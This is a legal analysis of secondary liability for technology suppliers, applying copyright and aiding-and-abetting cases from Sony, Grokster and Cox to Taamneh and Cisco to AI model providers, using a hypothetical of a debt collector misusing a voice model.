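Lin's spreadsheet example helps distinguish a tool from a delegated function. An employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter applicants by birth date has made the discriminatory choice itself, while one who asks Workday which applicants look promising has left at least part of that choice to Workday. Because the distinction depends on who makes the judgement, a complicated program can still be a tool, and a simple one could take over a function if the vendor had chosen the criteria.

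Agency will be hard to apply in some cases. An employer that writes its own list of required skills, uses Workday to match applications against it and still reads all the low-scoring applications has delegated much less than an employer that discards them unread. The vendor may have sold both employers the same software with the same settings, and it may not know how either uses the scores. Agency is therefore a less predictable basis for liability than the product rules in *Garcia*, under which a defective component remains defective however careful the customer is.

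A foundation model provider is usually further from the decision than Workday. Suppose Workday had built its screening tool on another company's language model. The model would read the applications and help rank them, so it would contribute more than an email program does. But employers would have delegated the screening to Workday and would have no agreement with the model provider, which might not know its model was used in hiring. *Mobley* gives little support for calling that provider the employers' agent. The argument would be much stronger if the provider sold employers its own ready-made recruiting agent.

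The voice model's provider would likewise have taken over work that the collection firm's employees used to do if it had advertised an automated debt collector that decided whom to call and what to demand. In the example, though, the firm wrote the instructions and decided to threaten people and impersonate the police, while the model chose the words of each threat. Even a provider that had taken over more of the work would not automatically be liable under *Mobley*, because that case relied on statutes that expressly include an employer's agents. The woman would need a law that places a similar duty on those who act for debt collectors, or evidence that the provider had committed a wrong of its own.

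## Video recorders, file sharing and internet access in copyright law

The US Supreme Court has ruled three times on whether a company that supplies a general technology is liable when its customers use it to copy other people's work. It ruled for the maker of a video recorder in 1984, against two file-sharing companies in 2005 and for an internet provider in March 2026. In all three cases, the copyright owners accused the supplier of contributory infringement, secondary liability for someone else's breach of copyright. The 2026 ruling made contributory infringement much harder to prove, and within months several news publishers had dropped that claim against OpenAI and Microsoft.

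### The Betamax

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They sought damages from Sony and an order to stop it from making and selling the machine, but asked for nothing from the people who taped their programmes. Sony won at trial and lost on appeal. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of trial, and companies had sold about 10 million by the time the Supreme Court heard the case. The justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Justice O'Connor had second thoughts and Sony won 5–4.

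Most owners used the Betamax for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme they would otherwise miss, watching it once and erasing it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), Justice Stevens gave two reasons for treating this as lawful. Many copyright owners did not object to it, including the major sports leagues and the children's television presenter Fred Rogers. Even without permission, it was fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the copying hurts the owner's market. The studios had admitted that they had suffered no harm so far.

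Some people also built up libraries of tapes, which was harder to defend. Justice Stevens did not have to decide whether this was lawful, because one large lawful use was enough to protect the video recorder's maker from liability.

In Sony v. Universal (1984), Justice Stevens held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". He took this rule from patent law, under which a company can be liable for selling a part specially made for someone else's patented invention, but not for selling a "staple article" that has other substantial uses. Otherwise, the owner of one patent could control the trade in ordinary goods. Stevens saw the same danger in copyright. Universal and Disney owned the copyright in well under 10 percent of television programming, and a win would have given them power over the video recorder,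 which other broadcasters and their viewers wanted. He declined to say how much lawful use counts as substantial.

Stevens also relied on the fact that Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale. He contrasted this with earlier cases in which the supplier had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control how the infringer used the work. In a 1911 case, a company made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and advertised it for public showing. That company had supplied the story itself, whereas Sony sold only a machine, and the studios broadcast the programmes that people recorded on it.

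### Evidence of a bad purpose

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Napster, an earlier music-sharing service, had kept a central index of the files on offer, and it shut down when it could not comply with a court order. The newer programs had no central server, so neither company could see who was copying what. A federal appeals court relied on the Betamax case to rule for them, reasoning that the software had lawful uses and that the companies did not know about any particular infringement in time to stop it.

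The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in 2005. Justice Souter's opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in its collection of judgments, gives the Betamax rule a narrower meaning. Judges may not infer a bad purpose merely from the design or sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. But if other evidence shows that a company distributed its product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", the company is liable for the infringement that follows. This is called inducement, and there was a lot of evidence for it:

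- Both companies went after former Napster users. StreamCast drafted an advertisement that asked where those users had gone "when the lights went off at Napster". Grokster put code in its website so that people who searched for Napster would find Grokster.
- StreamCast's executives monitored how many songs by certain commercial artists were available on its network, and wanted more copyrighted songs than rival networks had. Its users could search specifically for "Top 40" songs. Grokster's newsletter promoted popular copyrighted material.
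- When users wrote to ask how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded, both companies helped them.
- StreamCast's chief technology officer said that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would get the company into the news.
- Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring.
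- Both companies earned their money from advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

It did not matter whether StreamCast had ever run the advertisement, since even a draft can be evidence of a company's purpose. But Souter wrote that neither the missing filter nor the advertising income would have been enough without the other evidence. Knowing about infringement would not be enough either, and neither would giving customers ordinary technical support and product updates.

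A supplier of synthetic voices could apply most of this list to its own business. If its sales team offered debt collectors a voice "they'll think is the police", that would be close to StreamCast's advertisement. Selling a realistic voice without any filter would not be, but a lawyer who already had the sales pitch as evidence would also cite the missing filter.

### A billion dollars for doing too little

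In the third case, Sony Music and other record labels hired a firm to find people who were sharing their copyrighted songs online, and the firm traced the sharing to particular internet connections. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the internet provider Cox Communications received at least 163,148 notices about its subscribers over two years.

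Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and could end in disconnection. In those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The labels sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement. Cox had traced repeated infringement to specific accounts and kept serving them because it did not want to lose the revenue.

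On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but only seven joined Justice Thomas's opinion. It held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. It had made some effort to discourage infringement, though not a strong one, and internet access has many lawful uses.

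For more than 50 years, federal appeals courts had used a broader standard. A company that knew about infringement and materially contributed to it was liable, even if it had not encouraged anyone to infringe. Thomas rejected this standard mainly because the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement, so he thought the Court should not extend that liability beyond its own precedents. Ochoa found this reasoning weak because Thomas did not discuss the lower courts' decisions, and because Congress in 1976 had expected judges to continue developing this area of law. In Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case*, Laura Heymann described the opinion as a "we said what we said" approach to judging. Other scholars liked the result, including Cotropia and Gibson (2026), who called it "a welcome corrective" in *Getting Online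 Copyright Right*.

### A supplier that knows and could stop

Unlike Sony, which could not take back a Betamax it had sold, Cox could disconnect a customer's account and routinely did so for nonpayment. Under the broader standard, this power mattered once a company knew enough about infringement. In 2007, for example, another appeals court held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on the system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and did not take them.

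After *Cox*, knowing about infringement and having the power to stop it are not enough to make a provider liable for contributory infringement. Mass Law Blog concludes that a provider can ignore notices about infringing material as long as it does not actively promote infringement. Ochoa objects that Thomas overlooked the difference between a product and a service. The maker of a video recorder knows that some buyers will break the law but not which ones, whereas a service provider may learn which customer is doing so while still supplying that customer.

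Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but for different reasons. She wanted to keep liability for aiding and abetting available in copyright cases, as it is in other areas of law. This liability requires that the supplier intended to help the wrongdoer succeed, but a court can sometimes infer that intent from what the supplier knew. She would let a judge or jury conclude that a company intended a particular wrong if it was substantially certain that its help would lead to that wrong and it went ahead anyway.

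Sotomayor did not think it reasonable to infer that Cox wanted to help an infringer whose identity it did not know. The notices Cox received identified only an internet connection. In a family home, the infringer could be a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served university housing, hospitals and smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own.

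The debt collector's account with the voice-model provider is different because a single firm controls it and uses it to make threatening calls. If the provider's staff had investigated the account, they would know fairly precisely who would make the next call and what it would be like. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, the provider could be liable on those facts. Under Thomas's rule, it would win unless it had promoted the scheme or built a service with no real lawful use.

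Sotomayor also worried that internet providers, if they were not liable in the first place, would have little reason to qualify for the safe harbour, a set of protections against copyright claims that Congress created in 1998. To qualify, they must have a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. She wrote that providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", regardless of what they know about their users or whether they act. Mass Law Blog reports that Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" under the rule Cox wanted. Thomas answered only that the 1998 law had created new defences, not new liability.

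Her concern applies most to companies that only connect people to the internet. Ochoa expects companies that host other people's files to keep removing infringing material, because copyright owners can still sue them on other grounds that do not require intent, and the safe harbour covers those claims too. Even Thomas's rule gives a supplier some reason to send warnings, since he counted Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not induced infringement. But if 32 disconnections after 163,148 notices are enough to avoid liability, suppliers have much more reason to have a policy than to enforce it.

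### Supervision and profit

Vicarious liability is one of the claims that *Cox* did not affect. A company is vicariously liable if it has the legal right and practical ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. The copyright owner does not have to prove that the company knew about the infringement. The doctrine grew out of an employer's responsibility for its employees, but courts have extended it well beyond employment.

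An online service often meets the first requirement easily. Ochoa says that most courts have been satisfied if the company can cut off the user's access. Cox could do that, so the dispute was about whether it profited from the infringement. The Fourth Circuit ruled for Cox on this point because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. About 13 percent of Cox's traffic came from file sharing, and some of the worst offenders paid for faster connections, but they might have wanted the speed for films or games. The labels had no evidence that people had chosen Cox or paid it more because they could infringe. The Supreme Court declined to hear the labels' appeal on this point in June 2025 (docket *No. 24-181*).

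Providers of AI models often charge by the amount of use instead of a flat fee, so each infringing answer brings in a little money. That seems more like a direct benefit than Cox's subscriptions did. But under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, copyright owners would probably still need to show that the chance to infringe attracted customers. They might manage this for an image generator that people use to draw famous cartoon characters, but it would be much harder for a general office assistant. Ochoa expects similar arguments over services that earn money from advertising, and thinks some courts will accept them.

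Like the control test for biometric data, vicarious liability rewards suppliers that give up control. The appeals court in *Grokster* refused to hold the file-sharing companies vicariously liable because they could not supervise their users. The rule does less damage in employment, because employers have other good reasons to supervise their employees. A software company can more easily redesign its product so that it cannot supervise its users.

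### The claims that disappeared

News publishers and authors have sued AI companies for directly infringing copyright by copying their work to train models. Some also argued that the companies were responsible when users got a chatbot to reproduce protected text. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports that, almost a year before *Cox*, a federal court in New York let contributory infringement claims proceed against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in lawsuits by *The New York Times*, other newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting.

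On 11 June 2026 OpenAI argued that *Cox* barred the contributory claim of four news companies, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The New York Times (2026) agreed that the Supreme Court had "reshaped" the standard, and asked to amend its complaint rather than defend its old claim. Shopifreaks' *New York Times moves to amend its copyright suit* (2026) describes the proposed new theory that Microsoft built a custom supercomputer to help OpenAI train on copyrighted articles without permission. The custom design mattered because the newspaper now had to show inducement or a service tailored to infringement. The alleged infringer also changed, from the chatbot's users to OpenAI itself.

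On 6 August, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let the newspapers expand their claims against Microsoft because they had not justified changing their theory so late in the case (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*). He therefore did not decide whether a supercomputer built for one AI company could count as a service tailored to infringement. One difficulty with that argument is that the same machine can train a model on licensed text.

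Stein also permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes the order, along with a similar one for the digital publisher Ziff Davis. Stein permanently dismissed Ziff Davis's active contributory claim, but he dismissed its claims about several newer models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis may bring them again. The Center for Investigative Reporting had already dropped its contributory claim.

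These orders carry less weight than a contested ruling would, because the plaintiffs had agreed to give up the claims. Microsoft (2026) still used them in a September motion against book authors who are suing it in the same group of cases, quoting Stein's statement that material contribution "is not a valid theory" of contributory infringement.

Another group of news companies, led by Advance Local, also dropped its contributory claim. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicts that most of the remaining plaintiffs will do the same or lose. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics also backed away from their contributory claim after *Cox*, even though it had survived the pleading stage in October 2025.

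The outcomes of these claims have varied. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let authors add a contributory infringement claim to a lawsuit that was almost three years old, although he called the decision "quite difficult".

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. accuse Midjourney, which makes an image generator, of infringing the copyright in their films and characters. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to throw out the contributory claim, arguing that the studios had no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce any (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied in August that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright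 Case*).

Both sides are right about the law, so the claim depends on what Midjourney did to attract users. If it had advertised with pictures of the studios' characters, it would look more like StreamCast than Cox. The lawsuit will continue even if the studios lose this argument, because they also accuse Midjourney itself of copying their work. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to copy the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

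In the OpenAI cases, too, the company's own copying has become the main issue. By early November, Judge Stein was considering whether he could decide the central questions without a trial. Outsiders had filed 52 briefs, most of them supporting the copyright owners, according to *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs*, which Harfield (2026) wrote for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners.

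### Treating the provider as the copier

A copyright owner who can prove that the AI company itself made an unlawful copy does not have to prove intent under *Grokster* or *Cox*, because direct infringement does not require it. Morrison Foerster expected *Cox* to draw more attention to direct liability for this reason. Two European courts had already considered such claims in November 2025 and disagreed about whether a model can contain a copy of a work it was trained on.

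GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT produce much of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, and that the user who types the prompt is responsible for the answer. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot's answers matched the original lyrics too closely to be a coincidence, and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics. In its view, lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are a copy even if they are only there as numbers. The German exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis, did not cover this copying.

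The court also held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's answers. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed and trained the models, and run the service. The users had only asked simple questions, so the wording of the answers came from the models. The judgment was open to appeal when issued, and it does not bind courts in other countries.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly ruled against Getty Images, a photo agency that sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty gave up its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about the generator's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. English lawyers call this secondary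 infringement, but it concerns dealing in unlawful copies and has little to do with helping a customer infringe.

Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a downloadable model, can be an "article" under the law. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its parameters did not store Getty's photographs and never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had produced images with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Smith held Stability responsible for those images, rejecting its argument that the users who wrote the prompts were to blame.

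The two courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. In Munich, the judges could read the lyrics in the chatbot's answers and infer what the model contained. Getty's remaining copyright claim did not rest on such outputs. Still, Smith's reasoning would make it hard to treat most image generators as infringing copies, while the Munich reasoning applies to any text that a model can be shown to have memorised.

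Both courts refused to put all the blame for a model's output on the person who typed the prompt, so they were closer on this point than the headlines suggested. An American plaintiff could make a similar argument from the Betamax case. Sony's video recorder copied whatever its owner chose to record, but Sony never supplied the programmes. A model that has memorised a song supplies the lyrics itself, which makes its provider look more like the company that filmed *Ben-Hur* than like Sony.

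Neither case involved a chain of firms like the one behind the debt collector's calls. OpenAI both trained the models and ran the chatbot that gave out the lyrics. If a karaoke company had built its own app on OpenAI's model, OpenAI would still have chosen the training data, but the karaoke company would have run the service. The Munich court would then have had to decide whether OpenAI, the karaoke company or both had copied the songs.

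The woman in the voice-model example may be able to avoid relying on secondary liability in the same way, by arguing that the provider's own system produced the spoken threats and the provider therefore did more than help the collector. This argument is easier to make in copyright law, because copying is unlawful whatever the copier knew. Most torts that fit a threatening phone call require some fault, and the provider can answer that the collector chose the purpose of the words and who would hear them.

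### Should a rule about copying govern injuries?

The Supreme Court decided *Cox* only under copyright law, but lawyers for AI companies will try to use it in cases about physical harm. Ronald Mann, writing for SCOTUSblog, expected it to come up in disputes over errant AI.

Voice-model providers can make a reasonable case for protection under the Betamax rule. Stevens himself described contributory infringement as part of the broader question of when it is just to hold one person accountable for what another does. A voice model has far more honest users than dishonest ones, and the honest users would suffer if the provider withdrew it or charged more to cover lawsuits. Souter wrote that the rule leaves "breathing room for innovation", and a company deciding whether to release a model needs that room whether it fears lawsuits from record labels or over hospital bills. The rule is also fairly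 easy to apply. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, praises it for placing liability on those most responsible for the harm, who in the voice-model case would be the debt collectors.

But Stevens's main argument depended on copyright being a limited monopoly. He did not want two film studios to control a machine they had not invented and other broadcasters welcomed. A woman who sues for compensation over a stay in hospital has no monopoly to extend, and winning would not give her the power to license voice models or keep them off the market. The provider might still withdraw the model if enough people sued, but that is an argument about cost, which judges can weigh against the harm.

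The Betamax also did very little harm. Most of the copying was lawful, and the studios admitted that it had not hurt them yet. The law had good reason to tolerate some unlawful copying so that everyone else could record television. Broken bones and heart attacks are more serious harms, and they fall on people who get no benefit from the product. Copyright damages can also be far out of proportion to the loss. The statute let the jury in *Cox* award almost $100,000 a work without evidence that the labels had lost that much. Courts usually tie compensation for an injury more closely to what the injured person suffered, although claims by thousands of people, or punitive damages, could still ruin a supplier.

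Thomas's reluctance to expand liability is also less persuasive outside copyright. He thought Congress should decide who else is liable under the Copyright Act because Congress wrote it. But judges made most of negligence law, and they have always decided how far a duty of care extends. A negligence claim against the provider would also concern the provider's own carelessness, while *Cox* is about responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else.

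The Supreme Court has not applied the *Cox* rule even throughout intellectual property law. In a 1982 trade mark case, it said that a company is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trade mark. Ochoa points out that Thomas rejected almost the same standard for copyright. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge the trade mark standard, which stands for now, and sees no good reason why general principles of secondary liability should differ between the two fields. Trade mark law exists partly to prevent people from being deceived, and what happened to the woman is closer to deception than to the sharing of songs.

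The facts of *Cox* also made disconnection look unusually harsh. A household that loses its internet connection may lose access to work, school and banking because one teenager shared some music. Ochoa, who preferred Sotomayor's approach, thought this penalty disproportionate. By contrast, closing the debt collector's voice model account would mainly stop the debt collector. The provider might sometimes cut off an honest firm by mistake, but it could investigate first, and the firm could usually buy a voice model elsewhere.

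The Betamax rule seems worth keeping for injuries. A provider should not have to pay for every fraud just because it released a model that fraudsters can also use. It is much harder to justify extending *Cox* to a provider that has read the complaints, listened to the calls and kept selling calls to the collector.

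## Guns and surveillance systems, and when a sale counts as helping a wrongdoer

*Cox* limits copyright claims, so the woman the debt collector frightened could still argue that the voice-model provider aided and abetted the collector's fraud. The leading American cases on aiding and abetting involve a burglar's household, terrorists, gun traffickers and a surveillance system. Suppliers have won most of them, but often because they dealt with the wrongdoer at a distance or because no statute allowed the suit.

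### The burglar's bookkeeper

In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for a killing he committed during a burglary, though she was not there and may not have known about that burglary. The burglar, Bernard Welch, shot Michael Halberstam, a Washington doctor, in 1980 after Halberstam came home and surprised him. Welch's partner had lived with him for five years while he stole, and she kept the accounts and typed the letters for his sales of stolen goods.

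The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* restates the *Halberstam* test in three parts. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. While helping, the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in something illegal or wrongful. The defendant must also have helped knowingly and substantially.

Welch's partner could be liable for the killing without knowing that he would kill someone. It was enough that she knew he was making his living from some kind of crime at night, because violence is a foreseeable result of that. By the same logic, a provider that knowingly helped a firm threaten people would not have to foresee that one of them would end up in hospital.

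### Services open to everyone

On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and the terrorist group ISIS claimed the attack. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US federal law that makes people who aid and abet international terrorism pay damages. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family claimed that ISIS had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and failed to stop it.

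Courts weigh six factors to decide whether help was substantial. The facts in the two cases were very different:

| Factor | The burglar's partner | The social media companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act assisted | Burglary for profit, which depended on selling the stolen goods | Terrorism, which did not depend on any one platform |
| Amount of help | Little for any one burglary, but essential over time | The same services that other users received |
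| Presence at the wrong | Absent | Absent |
| Relationship with the wrongdoer | Lived with him | Dealt with ISIS supporters at arm's length |
| State of mind | Knew he was a criminal and wanted his business to succeed | Knew ISIS supporters used the platforms, with no sign of wanting to help them |
| Duration | Five years | Several years, mostly by failing to remove content |

In May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." The family mainly accused the companies of failing to act, which rarely counts as help unless the law imposes a duty to act. The companies' algorithms did recommend content, but they matched posts of every kind with the users likely to want them. Thomas compared the platforms to mobile phones and email, which criminals also use, and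 found that such companies have no general duty to cut off customers they discover doing wrong.

He treated knowledge and assistance as connected. Tomaszewski explains in an analysis of the ruling that courts often accept weaker proof of one when there is stronger proof of the other. The family had little proof of either, and they did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan or carry out the attack.

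A critic writing for Lawfare argued that the Court had effectively rewritten the statute by letting judges consider factors outside *Halberstam*, the framework Congress had chosen for terrorism cases. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press suggested in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* that the ruling could also clarify aiding and abetting outside terrorism cases, wherever a statute does not define the term. State courts need not follow the ruling when they apply their own tort law, though many will probably find it persuasive.

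Thomas left room for liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that selling it to terrorists could itself be aiding and abetting. He cited a 1943 case about Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company that kept sending a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. An ordinary account with a voice-model provider resembles a Twitter account, but one that makes 10,000 calls a day, each opening with the speaker stating a police rank, looks more like the doctor's morphine orders if someone at the company has noticed the pattern.

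### Mexico and the gun dealers

Mexico blamed American gun companies for arming its drug cartels. It sued seven manufacturers and one distributor for billions of dollars, according to the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), a federal statute, bars most lawsuits against the gun industry over other people's crimes. Mexico therefore needed an exception for companies that "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute" on selling or marketing guns (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025). The violation must also have caused the harm.

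Dealers commit a crime if they knowingly sell to a straw purchaser, someone who buys a gun on behalf of a trafficker. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who did this. It alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to restrict practices such as bulk sales, and designed some guns, including a pistol named after the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, to appeal to cartels.

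A trial judge dismissed the case and a federal appeals court revived it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the gun companies. Justice Kagan accepted for the sake of argument that some dealers broke the law and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had accused the industry of helping with a whole category of crime, without identifying particular illegal sales that a manufacturer had assisted. An accusation that broad required stronger evidence that the companies took part in the crimes.

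Mexico's claim was difficult partly because manufacturers mostly sell to distributors, which sell to dealers, and Mexico had not explained how each manufacturer knew which dealers its guns would reach. Refusing to police those dealers was a failure to act, like the social media companies' failure to remove accounts. As for the designs, millions of law-abiding Americans buy military-style rifles, and Kagan would not infer from the pistol's name that its maker wanted to arm cartels.

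Indifference was not enough because an accomplice has to want the crime to succeed, and a manufacturer that doesn't care where its guns go has not necessarily tried to bring any crime about. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make follow the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Justice Jackson, who wrote separately, stressed that Mexico had not identified the dealers who supposedly committed the crimes. She wrote that Mexico was faulting the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, 2025).

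The voice-model provider could use only some of this reasoning. It sells access directly to the debt collector, so it can't argue that a distributor stood between them, and the woman can name the customer and give the date of the call. But she might still lack evidence that the provider wanted the scheme to work, or did anything for this customer that it did not do for everyone.

### Careless distribution

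A supplier can be negligent without wanting a crime to occur. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had carelessly let their products flow into the illegal market. A federal jury found 15 of 25 manufacturers careless but awarded damages against only three, mainly for injuries to a survivor, Steven Fox. The gun used to shoot him was never recovered, so the judge set each company's share of the damages according to its share of the national handgun market. Together the three owed about 13 percent of the total.

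The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether state law supported the verdict, and the New York court said it did not. The manufacturers had no duty to control the criminals, because they had no relationship with them and little practical ability to stop them. A gun might pass through a distributor, a dealer, a lawful owner and a thief before anyone fired it at the victim. The judges also worried that a duty to everyone whom a gun might injure would have no clear limit. Gun violence was foreseeable, but that alone did not create a duty to prevent it.

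However, the court suggested that a manufacturer might have a duty to stop supplying a particular distributor if it knew, or had reason to know, that the distributor was regularly selling large numbers of guns into the trafficking market. The plaintiffs had no such evidence and had instead challenged broad categories of sales. Unlike these manufacturers, a provider of hosted access can see a customer's account and close it, so the reasoning in *Hamilton* protects the provider much less once it has reason to suspect a particular customer.

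Congress passed PLCAA in 2005 in response to many lawsuits of this kind, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (2025). A victim can still sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to use it dangerously. The law also allows claims for breach of contract or warranty, and for a defect that causes injury when someone uses the gun as intended or in a foreseeable way. But if someone deliberately fires a gun while committing a crime, the statute treats that act as the only cause of the injury, so a claim that the gun lacked a safety feature is unlikely to succeed.

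Families from Sandy Hook, the Connecticut primary school where a gunman killed 20 children and six adults in 2012, sued the gunmaker Remington using the exception that Mexico later tried to use. They argued that Remington had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by advertising its Bushmaster rifle as suited to violent, military-style attacks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court voted four to three to let the claim proceed. Remington went bankrupt, and its insurers agreed in 2022 to pay nine families $73 million. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the gunman.

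Several states have since written laws to fit the exception. New York passed one in 2021 that requires gun companies to keep reasonable controls against theft, straw purchases and trafficking, and lets the state or an injured person sue a company that does not. California, New Jersey and Illinois, among others, have similar laws. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the industry's attempt to have the New York law struck down as a whole, though companies can still challenge particular uses of it. The Supreme Court did not decide in Mexico's case whether such laws satisfy the exception, and Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that the companies did not win complete protection.

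Under these laws, a manufacturer that fails to supervise its dealers breaches its own duty, so a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer wanted the dealer to break the law. A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring voice-model providers to investigate credible complaints of impersonation.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco Systems, an American maker of networking equipment, allegedly did much more for its customer than a gun manufacturer does for a dealer. In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party banned organisations of the spiritual movement Falun Gong and began a violent campaign against its members. The party planned a national internet surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find them. Chinese engineers could not yet build such a system, so the party invited American companies to submit designs.

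Falun Gong members sued in 2011, alleging that Cisco had won this work by promising to help the persecution. According to Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Cisco offered in its marketing materials in China to tailor the system to the party's campaign, and called Falun Gong members "viruses" in internal files. Its engineers in California allegedly built tools that analysed patterns of online activity to identify individual members, then kept supporting and expanding the system. The plaintiffs alleged that officials used the information to arrest and torture people, and threatened their relatives to make them give up their beliefs.

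If these allegations are true, Cisco adapted the system to a wrongful purpose that it knew about and advertised, rather than selling a general network that the police later misused. Under the *Halberstam* factors, this would be a much stronger case than *Taamneh* or Mexico's.

The Supreme Court ordered the claims dismissed on 23 June 2026 without deciding that question, because two federal statutes did not allow them. One, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, lets federal courts hear lawsuits by foreigners over torts that violate international law. In 2004 the Court had left open a narrow possibility that judges could recognise new kinds of claim under it. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, ruled that out. She reasoned that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, and that lawsuits over abuses by foreign governments can interfere with foreign policy. Since judges could not create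 a claim for the underlying violations, they could not create one for aiding and abetting them either.

The other statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act, does give victims a right to sue a person who "subjects" someone to torture. One plaintiff used it to sue two Cisco executives. Barrett read "subjects" to mean causing someone to undergo torture, which does not cover everyone who helped the torturer. Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with her about this statute but not about the older one, so only Sotomayor would have allowed the torture claim.

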